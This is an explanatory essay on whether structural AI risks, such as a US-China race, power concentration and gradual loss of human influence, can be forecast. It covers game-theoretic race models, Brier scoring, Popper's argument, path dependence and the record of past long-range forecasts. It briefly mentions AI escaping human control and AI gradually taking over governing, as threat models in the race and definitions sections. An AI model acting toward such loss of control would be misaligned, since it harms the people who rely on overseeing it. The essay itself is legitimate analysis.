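# Can structural risks from transformative AI be forecast accurately?

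## What is a structural risk, and what would an accurate forecast of one be?

Structural risks from artificial intelligence (AI) are harms that arise from interactions among many people, companies, states and AI systems. The usual examples are arms races, the concentration of power and the slow loss of human influence over institutions. A forecast of such a risk has to predict both how fast the technology will advance and how governments and societies will react to it. Researchers disagree about whether such forecasts can be accurate.

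The best-known case is the race between the United States and China. In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) describes a common argument in conversations about AI safety that America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but cannot do so unless China does, and China will not. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said in September 2026 that a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge over China. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, published in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, Qi (2026) reported the remark alongside the views of Chinese experts who see American calls for a slowdown as another way to hold China back. Each side has a reason to distrust the other's caution. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) writes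 that without information about the other country's testing and safeguards, leaders in both will "assume the worst".

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the logic with numbers in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). Suppose the United States is close to building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people in nearly every domain. It believes that building the system carries a 10% chance of a loss of control that threatens human survival. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build the system, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. A government that cares above all about its own survival considers those two outcomes equally bad, so it builds the system because a 10% risk is lower than a 20% risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit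 risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

Katzke and Futerman do not think the race is inevitable. They model it as a trust dilemma, a game in which both players do best by cooperating but each should defect if the other will. If both states hold back, each gets 10, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table fits the paper's argument only if the column player's payoff comes first.) A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p* expects 10*p* from holding back and 1 + *p* from racing, so holding back is the better choice when *p* is above about 11%. If the 0 is changed to −20 to represent subjugation, that threshold rises to about 72%. Two states that would both prefer mutual restraint may therefore race or hold back, depending on what they believe about each other and how much they fear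 coming second.

### Three definitions of structural risk

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, introduced the idea of structural risk to AI policy. Analysts at the time sorted AI risks into misuse, where somebody uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories cover only the last step in a causal chain. They give the example of the European railways of 1914, whose interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation. According to one prominent interpretation, which historians still dispute, this helped cause the First World War, although the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe propose asking whether a change in one agent's behaviour would have much effect on the level of risk, and argue that in many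 situations it would not. They suggest that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope had become so steep than what set it off.

AI can change the structure in which states and companies act. If it helped states track missiles and submarines, a nuclear power might fear for its ability to retaliate and escalate first in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. Structure can also change what people do with AI. An Uber self-driving car that killed someone in 2018 had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, and an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors.

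*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), uses this perspective to define structural risks as harms that arise from the dynamics among several people, organisations or AI systems, and that changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented. The paper later describes them as harms that no human or AI intends, and whose causes stretch over so long a period that there is in principle plenty of time to counteract them. A nuclear crisis that escalates in hours could fit the first definition but would not fit the second, while a gradual handover of political and economic responsibilities to AI, one of the paper's own examples, fits both.

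*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) defines structural risks most broadly and sorts them by where the causal chain begins. "Antecedent structural causes" are existing pressures that lead to a hazard, as when competition pushes a company to release a model before testing it thoroughly. "Antecedent AI system causes" start from the technology, as when recommendation algorithms polarise a public or a capable model makes it easier to build a biological weapon. "Deleterious feedback loops" are cycles in which the two kinds of cause reinforce each other, and Kilian treats them separately because they drive escalation.

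Zwetsloot and Dafoe offer a question to ask about any harm, DeepMind defines a class of harms, and Kilian maps causes, including much of what DeepMind would classify as misuse. Whether the Uber crash counts as structural depends on which approach is used. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use it as an example of structural causes, but one engineer could have prevented that death by leaving the brake enabled. By DeepMind's test, the single crash is therefore not structural, though a pattern of such crashes across an industry could be. Sam Clarke notes in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* that the category can be defined as the risks in which structural causes matter especially, but that its boundaries are then vague. Vague boundaries are tolerable in a policy discussion but are a defect in a forecast, because somebody must eventually decide whether the event happened. DeepMind's first wording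 comes closest to a usable rule. It defines a structural risk as a risk of harm that comes from the interaction and incentives of many actors, and that changing one person's or one system's behaviour would not have prevented.

### Transformative AI and deep uncertainty

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is usually defined by its abilities instead. Shah and colleagues, for instance, plan for systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. A system could reach that level while law, cost or public resistance kept its effects small for years, so a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive is partly a forecast about society.

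How far such forecasts can go depends on the distinction between risk and uncertainty, which the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921. Knight used "risk" for cases where "the distribution of the outcome in a group of instances is known" (quoted by Roger Spitz in the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *Redefining uncertainty in our unpredictable world*, 2026). An insurer with records of thousands of house fires faces risk. Uncertainty covers situations so nearly unique that there is no group of similar cases to count. Under deep uncertainty, which goes further, analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, the possible outcomes, the model that links causes to them, or their probabilities.

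The AI race fits this description rather well. Researchers disagree about how to model it. Katzke and Futerman see a trust dilemma, while others see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state gains by racing whatever its rival does. The same governments would be expected to behave differently in each game. The list of possible outcomes is also unsettled. *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) divides the future of advanced AI into 14 dimensions, including the speed of progress, race dynamics and international governance. Each dimension has three or four possible states, which gives 15,116,544 combinations. The team asked experts to rate the likelihood and impact of each state, and removed pairs of states that contradicted each other. This method puts the possibilities in order, but it cannot supply the group of instances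 that Knight's insurer has.

Nothing stops a forecaster from writing "15%" under deep uncertainty all the same. The number then expresses a degree of belief, and whether it deserves any trust is an empirical matter. (There are also ways to choose a policy without such numbers, which are a separate subject.)

### Two unknowns that move together

A structural harm occurs only if a technology can disturb the balance between actors and those actors respond badly. An accurate forecast therefore needs the probability of both happening together, as well as the probability of each. Suppose, with invented figures, that an analyst correctly gives fast AI progress a 50% chance and an international race a 55% chance. If the two are independent, the chance of a race amid fast progress is 27.5%. If governments compete because fast progress scares them, and so race in 90% of fast worlds and 20% of slow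 ones, the chance is 45%. If fear makes them hold back instead, and they race in 20% of fast worlds and 90% of slow ones, it is 10%. The analyst's two estimates are correct in all three cases, but the chance of a race amid fast progress varies more than fourfold.

Which way the link runs is itself in dispute. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a game in which two states choose between pausing work on superintelligence and racing, and assumed that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends on the gap between the states, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control and the uncertainty about whether superintelligence is within reach at all. Four patterns emerge:

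- both states pause, because catastrophe looks so costly that racing gains them nothing;
- both race, typically when they are neck and neck and each fears the other's first-mover advantage;
- both would prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each fears that the other will exploit it;
- the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up.

Technical news can shift the players from one pattern to another. In the model, confidence that superintelligence is achievable encourages racing, while moderate doubt makes a pause rational under more conditions, since neither side can be sure that racing would succeed. Fear of catastrophe discourages racing, and Roussel and colleagues argue that this fear is growing. We can't tell from the model which pattern the real world is in. Its key input is the harm that leaders perceive, so a forecaster would have to predict that too.

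Politics in turn affects the technology, creating a feedback loop. In Kilian's example, mutual mistrust led the United States to restrict China's access to cutting-edge chips, and the restrictions gave rise to a black market and sped up the development of China's own chip industry. A forecaster who projected Chinese computing power from past trends alone would have missed the restrictions, and could still have misjudged their effect even after foreseeing them.

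### How forecasters keep score

A probability forecast states how likely an event is to happen by a given date. The time between the forecast and that date is the forecast horizon. To be checkable, the forecast also needs resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether the event has happened. Events in September 2026 show why. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had asked the United States and China to pace AI development, and that both countries' leaders seemed uninterested. Eleven days later, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two governments had agreed to hold talks, with a first meeting due by November. That agreement would make a forecast of "cooperation on AI safety in 2026" correct if agreeing to talk counts as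 cooperation, but would leave it unresolved if only a slowdown counts. Attitudes are also hard to classify. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) describes Chinese technology and policy circles as sceptical of a slowdown, which falls short of rejecting it.

Forecasters often start from a base rate, which is how often a kind of event has happened in a chosen set of comparable cases. Shah and colleagues do this when they ask whether AI capabilities might leap suddenly for a given amount of computing power and research. They cite a search through the history of technology for abrupt jumps in measures that people were working hard to improve. The search found several jumps worth more than a century of earlier progress, but few enough that they consider a sudden leap in AI unlikely. They add that a big enough change of paradigm could make AI no longer comparable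 to the earlier cases, a caveat that applies to every base rate. Choosing comparable cases is even harder for structural risks, since one analyst may count all arms races, another only those between nuclear powers, and a third every general-purpose technology since the steam engine.

The accuracy of a set of forecasts depends on its calibration and discrimination. Forecasts are well calibrated when stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 20% of the events given a 20% chance happen. They discriminate well when they give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. The Brier score, which depends on both, is the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

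Suppose that two of ten democracies become authoritarian over a decade. Beforehand, Ana gave every country a 20% chance of becoming authoritarian. Ben gave a 60% chance to each of the two that became authoritarian and 10% to each of the others.

| Forecaster | The two that became authoritarian | The other eight | Cases expected | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% each | 20% each | 2 | 0.16 |
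| Ben | 60% each | 10% each | 2 | 0.04 |

Ana's score is (2 × 0.8² + 8 × 0.2²) ÷ 10 = 0.16, and Ben's is (2 × 0.4² + 8 × 0.1²) ÷ 10 = 0.04. Both expected two cases and two occurred, but only Ben identified which countries were more at risk.

A standard decomposition shows where the difference comes from. The Brier score equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for discrimination, plus a term for how mixed the outcomes were, here 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Ana has no penalty and no credit, which leaves 0.16. Ben has a penalty of 0.04, because *all* the events given 60% happened and none of those given 10% did, and a credit of 0.16. So on these ten countries Ana is the better calibrated of the two and much the less useful. (Ten cases are far too few to call Ben badly calibrated in general.)

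The score barely penalizes a forecaster for ruling out a rare catastrophe. If an event strikes one country in a hundred, a forecaster who gives every country a 0% chance scores 0.0100, and one who gives every country a 1% chance scores 0.0099.

### Three standards of accuracy

"Accurate" can mean at least three things, and a forecaster can meet one standard while failing another.

1. **Calibrated probabilities.** Events given 20% happen about a fifth of the time. Checking this takes many resolved forecasts, because a single outcome cannot show whether 20% was the right number.
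2. **Beating a simple baseline.** The forecasts score better than a cheap rule, such as giving every case the base rate or assuming that nothing changes. Ana *is* the base-rate rule, with the advantage of having guessed the rate exactly, and Ben cuts that rule's Brier score by three quarters.
3. **Being good enough to change a decision correctly.** Someone who uses the forecast acts differently from how they would have acted without it, and does better as a result.

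The third depends on the costs of acting as well as on the forecaster. Suppose a programme to protect a country's institutions costs 1 unit, always works, and averts a loss of 4. It is worth paying for wherever the danger exceeds 25%. A government that follows Ana's forecasts protects no countries and loses 8, while one that follows Ben's protects the right two and spends 2. Another forecaster, Carla, gives 24% to the two countries that fall and 19% to the others. Her Brier score is about 0.144, which beats the baseline, but all her forecasts are below 25%, so a government that follows them also loses 8.

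A crude forecast can be enough when the threshold is far from any plausible estimate. If the same programme averted a loss of 100, the government should pay for it whenever the danger exceeds 1%, so a dispute over whether the danger is 5% or 30% would not affect the choice. In the race between the United States and China, whether a crude forecast is enough depends on the payoffs. With Katzke and Futerman's original payoffs, the threshold is 11%, so a government should hold back whether it puts the chance of its rival's restraint at 30% or 70%. With the harsher payoff for coming second, the threshold is 72%, and the decision can depend on whether the right figure is 65% or 80%.

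## Are such forecasts impossible in principle?

Some philosophers and social scientists believe that no amount of skill or data could make long-range forecasts of human affairs accurate. They point to future discoveries, small differences that grow, accidents with lasting effects, forecasts that alter events, and outcomes that nobody has thought of.

### Future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). Popper was attacking "historicism", the belief that social science should predict history and can do so by discovering its laws or trends. Masrani, in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, quotes the argument at length. Its core is:

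1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. In Popper's words, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", since anyone who could describe a future discovery in full would already have made it. Popper also published a formal proof of this premise. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from population growth and limited resources but could not have known what later generations would learn about growing food.

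Popper's premise is true of the content of discoveries, but a forecaster often needs to know only when they will happen or how often. A chemist who doesn't know what a room-temperature superconductor would be made of can still give a 30% chance that somebody will find one by 2040. With enough forecasts like this, we could check whether chemists' percentages are reliable. Popper also conceded that his argument does not rule out "predicting that certain developments will take place under certain conditions", and that it applies to history only to the extent that new knowledge influences it.

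How much an outcome depends on new knowledge varies a lot. New knowledge will have little effect on how many 40-year-olds a country has in 2045, because they are all alive now. By contrast, a treaty to pause AI development would need a way to check that the other side was complying. Whether inspectors will have a reliable method in 2035 depends on what engineers invent, and nobody can look for weaknesses in a device that has not been designed. Popper's argument is strong in cases like this, where the content of the discovery decides the political result.

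Masrani applies the argument to forecasts of advanced AI, saying that climate scientists can look ahead to 2100 because they use physical laws, which always hold, while AI forecasters extend trends, which stop. Masrani also reports a reply from Max Daniel, a scholar at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, that the two cases differ only in degree because social and technological change will affect the climate too. Both have a point. Climate scientists deal with such change by making projections for a given level of emissions, which is the conditional kind of prediction that Popper allowed, and AI forecasters can do the same for a given growth in computing power. But physics links emissions to warming, and nothing as dependable links computing power to how governments act. *An Apologia for Theoretical History*, a reply to Popper, recommends looking for stable groups of local, "middle-range"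 laws instead of a universal one, though these would still have to be found for AI.

### Small differences that grow

Measurements of the present always contain errors, and in some systems even tiny errors grow until they swamp the forecast. If human affairs work like that, forecasting is hopeless beyond some horizon. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues point to the weather, where such errors upset computer simulations within weeks. They note that some observers consider long-range forecasting impossible for this reason.

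If an error doubles every *d* years, a forecast stays useful for *d* × log₂(*T*/*e*) years, where *e* is the initial error and *T* is the largest error the user can tolerate. If errors double every two years and the initial error is a hundredth of the tolerable one, the error reaches the limit after about 6.6 doublings, so the forecast is useful for about 13 years. Measuring the present a hundred times more accurately would add only another 13 years, and the 13 years after that would require a further hundredfold improvement.

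The same hundredfold improvement would extend the forecast horizon by about three years if the doubling time were six months, and by 66 years if it were ten years. World politics has no agreed doubling time, and there is no reason to expect a single one. Tetlock and colleagues consider it far-fetched that anyone could name the US president 25 years ahead, but less far-fetched that experts could foresee changes in national borders or in the list of nuclear powers, which are rare and have known causes. They compare this to structural engineering, where an engineer can't say when a house will slide down a hill but can estimate how the risk depends on the slope, the soil and the depth of the foundations. They call those who expect such pockets of predictability "meliorists", as opposed to "radical skeptics", and test the two views with forecasts of up to 25 years.

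Growing errors also damage calibration less than they damage discrimination. No meteorologist knows whether it will rain in London on a particular day next June, but one who forecasts the usual June frequency for every day will be well calibrated over the years. Beyond the horizon, a forecaster can fall back on the base rate, as Ana did with the ten democracies. But transformative AI has no long record of earlier cases from which to estimate a base rate.

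### How much of social life is predictable?

A poor forecast may result from missing knowledge or from chance. Two research projects tried to find out how much each contributes. Both measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a model accounts for. A model that always guesses the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to predict how many times Twitter users would pass on a link, using only information available before anyone had done so. They trained their models on the first three weeks of a month's 852 million tweets and tested them on the last week. Models that used only the content scored below 0.05. The best model scored 0.48, and the past success of the person who posted the link predicted almost as well alone as all the information combined.

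To see how much of the rest was luck, they simulated a network of 7 million users in which posts spread like an infection, so they knew exactly how infectious each post was and who had started it. When all posts were equally infectious, at a level typical of Twitter, the best possible score was about 0.93. When infectiousness varied by 15% from post to post, the best possible score fell to 0.60, even though they still knew every value. Errors in estimating infectiousness also lowered the score. In one set of runs, it dropped from 0.8 to below 0.6 as the error rose from 20% to 30%.

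Some things are easier to predict than a tweet's popularity, even with far less data. A country's borders next year are one example, because borders seldom move. So the lack of equally good data in most other fields does not show that the limit Martin and colleagues found on Twitter probably applies there, as they suggest. The simulation applies better to other fields, though it is greatly simplified. It shows that when a process amplifies chance, predictions still have a large error even with complete knowledge of the starting conditions.

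The second project was the Fragile Families Challenge, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020). The organisers gave 160 teams data on 4,242 American families, with 12,942 variables per family, covering a child's life from birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, the household's material hardship, eviction, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. They could see these outcomes for half of the families and had to predict them for the rest, which is easier than true forecasting.

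The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did only slightly worse than the winners and beat many of the teams. Three of its variables described the mother at the child's birth, and the fourth was an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The teams used very different methods, yet their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes.

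In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) then interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed. One girl's father had died after the last survey, her mother became depressed, and the girl's schoolwork suffered. One boy attended school online from the basement for a term, often playing video games there, and his grades averaged 1.75 on a four-point scale instead of the predicted 3.15. No survey at age nine could have recorded either event. A survey could in principle have measured other causes, such as the neighbour who got one child ready for school every morning.

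Salganik and colleagues stress that they studied particular outcomes in one group of people. Their result is weak evidence about aggregates. Across a whole city, accidents like these largely cancel out, so officials may be able to predict how many families will face eviction without knowing which ones. World politics involves fewer actors, so accidents are less likely to cancel out. A race between the United States and China, for example, involves two governments and a handful of companies, so one leader's illness or one laboratory's breakthrough can change the result. A forecaster of transformative AI also has no similar cases to learn from, whereas the teams had about two thousand. However, some features of states change much more slowly than a teenager's grades, which may make them easier to forecast.

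### Path dependence

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) uses the example of an island to show how chance events can have permanent effects. Everybody on the island gets a car at about the same time and may drive on either side of the road. The more drivers use one side, the better it is for others to join them, so eventually everyone drives on the same side. An observer can predict that much, but which side it is may depend on a small event in the first week, such as a dog running into the road.

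Arthur's general argument starts from increasing returns, where each person who chooses an option makes it more attractive to the next. Several outcomes are then stable, and events too small for any model to include determine which one occurs. Knowing everyone's preferences and costs is therefore not enough to predict the winner. With diminishing returns, as when each new dam has to use a worse site, the small events average out and the outcome is predictable.

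Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives a numerical version. Two technologies compete, and new users arrive in random order. Half of them prefer A by 2 points and half prefer B by 2 points, but every ten adoptions of a technology raise its value to everyone by 1 point. Once one technology is more than 20 adoptions ahead, its lead outweighs anyone's preference and all later users choose it. Until then, each new user is equally likely to choose either. The chance that A wins is 50% at the start, about 74% once A is ten ahead, and 100% once it is 21 ahead. A forecast made at the start is therefore no better than chance, while one made after the lead is decisive can hold for a very long time. The engineer George Stephenson took the gauge of the first modern railways from old coal tramways near Newcastle, and over half of the world's railway routes still use it.

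The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that people can look ahead. If a better technology is losing, its owner can sell it below cost until it catches up. Puffert replies that people seldom have such foresight when a technology is new. The objection has some force for AI, because governments and companies are deliberately trying to shape the outcome, and Arthur's model omits such efforts. But when two powerful rivals push in opposite directions, the winner is no easier to predict.

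Whether the argument applies to the AI race depends on whether being ahead brings increasing returns. If a lead in AI speeds up the leader's research, early chance events could decide who dominates. If laggards can copy cheaply, leads will shrink and those events will matter less. A forecaster has to determine which is the case before predicting a winner.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

In a later version of the model, Arthur (1989) found in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that lock-in can also get worse when people anticipate one another's choices. Published forecasts are one source of such expectations, which leads to another argument that accurate forecasting is impossible. People respond to a forecast, their response changes the probability of the event, and so a forecast that was right when written is wrong once it is public. McDonough's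 example is Karl Marx, who told capitalists what they had to fix by describing how capitalism would collapse.

Suppose a disaster has a 60% chance of happening if nobody acts, and the government responds to any published forecast of 50% or more by cutting that chance to 10%. A forecast of 50% or more makes the true chance 10%, and a lower forecast leaves it at 60%, so no published forecast can be correct. A correct forecast is possible if the response is gradual. For example, if each percentage point in the forecast leads people to reduce the chance by half a point, a published forecast of 40% is correct, because 60 − 0.5 × 40 = 40. When the chance changes smoothly with the forecast, there is always at least one forecast that remains correct after it is published.

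A forecast can also make itself come true. In the version of Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma with a threshold of about 72%, each government holds back only if it thinks the other is at least that likely to do the same. If both governments believed a published forecast that put the probability of the other's restraint at 60%, both would race. If the forecast were 80%, both would hold back. A forecast that both will race would therefore come true if both believed it, and so would a forecast that both will hold back, so a forecaster whom both governments trusted would help choose the outcome. A private forecast, or one that officials ignore, has no such effect.

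The usual remedy is a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of one event if another happens. "60% if the government does nothing and 10% if it acts" stays correct whatever the government does, and is more useful to the government. It also avoids penalizing forecasters whose warnings work. A forecaster who warns of a 60% chance of disaster and thereby prevents it gets a Brier score of 0.36, worse than the 0.25 for someone who answered 50%. But only one of the conditions ever occurs, so half of the forecast can never be checked.

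### Outcomes nobody has thought of

A forecaster who spreads 100% over a list of outcomes gives zero probability to anything not on the list. Some of the most important events in the coming decades may not be on anyone's list, in which case the listed probabilities would be wrong however careful the forecaster was. New evidence doesn't necessarily correct this, because under Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising probabilities, an outcome that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. A longer list only partly solves the problem. The 15 million combinations that Kilian, Ventura and Bailey generated, for example, all rearrange possibilities that somebody had already named.

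A forecaster can allow for unlisted outcomes by reserving some probability for "something else". If past lists by similar experts had missed what happened in four cases out of twenty, the forecaster might reserve 20% and scale the listed outcomes down to total 80%. This avoids overstating the listed probabilities, but it doesn't identify anything more for a government to prepare for.

Another approach is to ask about effects and leave the causes open. The question "Will fewer than 50 countries hold free elections in 2045?" covers every route to that result, including those that nobody has imagined. Forecasters who add up only the routes they can think of will still tend to underestimate the probability, so they should also check their figure against how often democracies have failed for any reason. For a harm without precedent, such as AI systems gradually taking over the work of governing,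 there is no such record to check against.

### Which AI forecasts remain possible

Structural risks are easier to forecast than accidents in one respect. If a race between two states is structural, it does not depend on how one official behaves in a meeting, and a forecaster can study the pressures on both sides. But this helps only once those pressures exist. Whether they build up at all may depend on small events years earlier, such as ones that determine which company takes the lead or whether a treaty passes by a few votes. Someone forecasting the 2040s from 2026 has to account for those events too.

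We therefore cannot forecast in detail, with dates, how AI will change world politics over several decades. Such a forecast would have to include what people will invent, who will win close contests and how people will react to the forecast itself, and better data would not supply these. Most of these objections don't apply to forecasts of broad quantities, such as the world's spending on computing power, at least for some years ahead. Nor do most of them apply to forecasts of a response under stated conditions, such as whether a government will restrict chip exports if its rival takes the lead. Both kinds of forecast may still be inaccurate. We can't work out from these arguments how quickly their accuracy declines, because the formula for error growth requires a doubling time, which we can estimate only roughly, from the record of past forecasts.

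## How accurate have forecasts of ten years or more been?

To find out how quickly forecasts lose accuracy, we need old forecasts whose dates have passed. Few of them are much use. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for studies of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, to help the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy decide how far to rely on such forecasts. The search turned up only a few large studies, and they shared many of the same defects:

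- Many forecasts are too vague to check. One from 1964 said that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but not how accurate a reliable forecast had to be.
- Others are precise, but the data are missing. A 1980 forecast said that 400 cities would have passed a million inhabitants by 2000. The researchers who checked it found two sources, neither with figures for 2000 itself.
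- Forecasters seldom gave probabilities. If half of someone's forecasts come true, that is excellent calibration for a person who was 50% sure of each and terrible calibration for one who was 90% sure.
- There is usually no baseline. Anyone can build up a fine record by predicting that the world's population will exceed 5 billion in ten years' time.
- Forecasters had little incentive to be accurate. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent long-range studies ever went back to check them.

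### Technology forecasts

Muehlhauser commissioned a new check, hoping to do better. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, collected 761 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, including United Nations population projections and NASA's plans for space, and determined the outcomes of 435. A forecast counted as a success if the event came within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 about 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. By this rule, 152 of the 435 forecasts (35%) succeeded.

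The success rate was about the same at every horizon: 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. But the rule allows larger errors on longer forecasts, from three years on a ten-year forecast to nine years on a 30-year one, so a steady success rate is what we would expect if errors grew in proportion to the horizon. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), an earlier study that Mullins also worked on, found that forecasts with shorter horizons were more accurate.

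Subject and method mattered more in Mullins's data. Population forecasts succeeded 41% of the time and economic forecasts 19%. Forecasts that extrapolated numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 30% for scenarios and 16% for expert opinion. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 study, so the low figure may reflect that study's faults more than those of experts in general. Fye and colleagues found that quantitative methods were better at predicting *when* something would happen and experts were better at predicting *whether* it would, which usually matters more for a structural risk.

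Trend analysis, models and scenarios beat the 21% success rate that Mullins estimated for random guesses, and by more than luck would explain. Mullins concluded that every method did better than guessing, but that is too generous to expert opinion, which scored 17% after some outliers were removed. The statistical test checked only whether a method was clearly *worse* than guessing, and 58 forecasts were too few to show that. The 21% estimate also assumes that an event was equally likely to happen at any time in a 59-year window, and Muehlhauser found this kind of benchmark unconvincing. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* reports that Fye and colleagues had earlier compared long-term technology forecasts with random guesses and concluded that the forecasts did worse.

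A famous book of predictions had a similar hit rate. In *The Year 2000* (1967), the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) asked a panel of eight experts to rate the forecasts. The panel judged about 45% accurate, according to *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016). The best-rated forecasts included the pervasive use of computers in business and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst included human hibernation for months or years and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright's explanation is that computing was already getting steadily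 cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to follow.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 innovations to arrive, which would make them very overconfident. If they had given each innovation a 90% chance, their Brier score would have been 0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9² = 0.45, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time.

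### Hit rates and confidence

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, read this record more favourably. He had argued that AI could make this the most important century in human history, and a common objection was that people who predict the distant future are nearly always wrong. To test this objection for *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022), he asked the research group Arb to score predictions from the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. All three were famous for their fiction, so the choice could not be criticised as favouring people whose forecasts had come true.

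Of the predictions at least 30 years ahead that Arb could score as right or wrong, Asimov got 44% right, Clarke 47% and Heinlein 32%. On the predictions Arb rated difficult, Asimov got 10 of 21 right, Clarke 14 of 24 and Heinlein 1 of 17. In 1964, for instance, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars, though a crewed expedition would be in the works. Karnofsky calls the overall record "mediocre" but not hopeless, and thinks today's forecasts of transformative AI deserve more trust because people have put much more work into them.

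Karnofsky also cites two checks of predictions that the inventor Ray Kurzweil made in 1999. The predictions about 2009 were right about as often as they were wrong, but those about 2019 were wrong almost three times as often as they were right. Kurzweil is only one forecaster, and his predictions about 2019 may have been bolder, but the drop in accuracy between ten and 20 years is large.

Muehlhauser and Karnofsky disagree more about how to judge forecasters than about the facts. Muehlhauser criticizes Kahn and Wiener for being nearly certain of predictions that were right less than half the time. Karnofsky accepts that past futurists were overconfident but treats this as a separate fault, which modern forecasters can correct by stating probabilities. He cares more about whether people can make interesting predictions that have a reasonable chance of being right. A 45% hit rate on surprising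 claims would be valuable to a reader who knew to treat each claim as 45% likely.

But Karnofsky admits that there is no clear benchmark for how surprising the predictions were, and that the verdict rests on reading them and judging how hard they were. Scoring them also takes judgement. One reader of Karnofsky's essay objected that Arb had marked Heinlein's 1949 prediction that space travel would arrive in much less than 50 years as wrong. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had an AI model rescore one of Asimov's articles by similar rules, and it agreed with Arb on seven of the ten predictions that both had identified.

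A more serious problem with hit rates is that they cover only what a forecaster chose to predict. To measure discrimination, we also need to know what probability the forecaster gave to events that did not happen. Success in forecasting technology also may not extend to politics. *Futurism's Track Record*, which is based on wide reading rather than a systematic count, reports that past futurists judged fairly well what would become technically feasible but showed little ability to foresee its long-term social consequences. Forecasts of structural risk are about those consequences.

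### A 25-year test in world politics

The psychologist Philip Tetlock's project Expert Political Judgment avoided most of these defects. Tetlock asked specialists for probabilities on precise questions about elections, economic growth, defence spending and similar matters, mostly one to five years ahead. The specialists struggled to do better than forecasters from other fields, or to beat simple extrapolation from base rates on changes of leader, policy and economic indicators. Muehlhauser points out that their forecasts were still better than chance at five years, and that their accuracy fell less than Tetlock later suggested when he wrote that it "declined toward chance five years out". People often quote that remark as proof that long-range forecasting is futile.

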